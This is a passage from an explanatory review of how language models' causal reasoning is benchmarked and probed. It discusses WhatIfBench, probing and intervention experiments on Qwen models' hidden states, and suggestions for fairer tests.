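Wang and colleagues say that even the best models are far from mastering the task, but they don't compare the models with people, so we don't know whether 64.6 is a poor score. The first measure assesses whether an answer spells out its causal links, not whether those links are true, so a careful account of impossible events could score well on it. The grader and the top-scoring model also come from the same company, and models may give higher scores to answers written in a style like their own. Still, a model couldn't produce a good answer by relying on a simple pattern in a question's wording, so WhatIfBench is less vulnerable to the shortcuts in CLadder.

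### Looking inside the models

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant information or because it has the information but doesn't use it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tried to separate these possibilities with 80 CLadder items that contradict common sense, for instance by saying that smoking prevents lung cancer. It tested several open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024.

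As a language model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each stage of its calculation. Ding and Zhang used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from these numbers. They trained it only on items that agree with common sense and then applied it to the others. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

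A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to work out the answer. The model may not use that information, just as a barometer's reading can predict a storm without affecting it. To find out whether the model's answer depends on what the probe detects, we have to intervene on the hidden state.

Ding and Zhang made three such interventions on Qwen models with 7 billion parameters:

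- **Removing the information.** They paired each question with one that swapped cause and effect, and measured how differently the model responded to the two. When they deleted the part of the hidden state that carried the difference, the gap between the responses shrank by 96%. Deleting a random part of the same size had almost no effect.
- **Adjusting it.** Changing the strength of that one part hardly affected the model's answers.
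- **Replacing the whole hidden state.** They took 42 questions that the model got wrong and copied in the hidden state from a matching common-sense question. The model then got 57% of them right.

The first result is the best evidence that the model uses the information. The last is less informative, because copying a hidden state from another question may simply copy that question's answer.

The probe may also have learned something other than causal direction. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct answers in their main experiment were partly tied to the questions' format. When they trained a probe on questions with one wording and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged only 67%. They also wrote more carefully controlled questions that distinguished direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, the probe for a larger Qwen model and the model's own answers were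 both right every time, so the gap between them disappeared.

Changing the question format closed most of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model too. It was right 26% of the time when it had to say whether one thing caused another, and 99% when it chose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. Ding and Zhang conclude that the difficulty lies in expressing the answer. But the two formats may not test the same thing. An arrow from smoking to cancer is correct whether smoking causes cancer or prevents it, so the model could have chosen the right arrow from general knowledge.

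GPT-5.5 got 95.2% of CLadder's questions of this kind right, so the results don't describe current models. But they show why a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information.

Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Dai and colleagues altered this reasoning partway through and checked whether the rest of the text, including the answer, remained consistent and reflected the change. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B passed this test 31% of the time before training on causal questions and 95% afterwards. The test is useful because written reasoning is evidence of how the model reached its answer only if the answer depends on it.

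### What a fair test would need

The experiments on people suggest several improvements, one of which is to give people and models the same task under the same conditions. The two students who checked CounterBench had practice, guidelines and more than a minute per question, whereas the models Clarke and colleagues tested had to answer in a single word and were not told the rules. Comparing untrained people and models on the same prompt would show whether the questions are hard or just unclear. Samiei and colleagues did this using a machine that responds to certain objects, and Dettki and colleagues did it using questions about common effects.

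The content should also be unfamiliar to the model. Nonsense names like "zuph" don't ensure this, because the model may have been trained on thousands of questions from the same program. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program and its questions private, or at least reporting how well a simple method like a random forest does after training on the public examples. They doubt that anyone could write a program whose questions contain no artificial patterns.

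Another improvement is to write pairs of questions that differ only in the causal graph. For example, the item about zuph could ask whether uvzi would be more than 30 percentage points more common if everyone had wibl than if nobody did. The answer is no, because the difference is 20 points. If one arrow is reversed, so that wibl affects zuph, all the figures can stay the same. But wibl now produces uvzi partly through zuph, so the whole difference of 52 points is due to wibl and the answer is yes. A model that ignored the graph would get one of the two questions wrong.

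Tests should also require models to choose their own interventions. Formal benchmarks supply the evidence, so they can't show whether a model would know what to test. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of how researchers test causal reasoning about particular situations, found few benchmarks on interventions of any kind. It also criticises benchmarks for relying on multiple-choice questions, which may allow shortcuts, and on final answers, which don't show where a model's reasoning went wrong. The games with unfamiliar machines avoid these problems, because researchers can see which tests a model chose and what it could have concluded from each.

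Researchers should report the pattern of a model's judgements as well as its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe studies in which GPT models tended to report causal relations in text that contained none, while some Qwen models did not infer a cause even when the text gave enough evidence. Two such models could be equally accurate on a balanced test, yet the first would lead a doctor to mistake coincidences for causes and the second to miss real causes.
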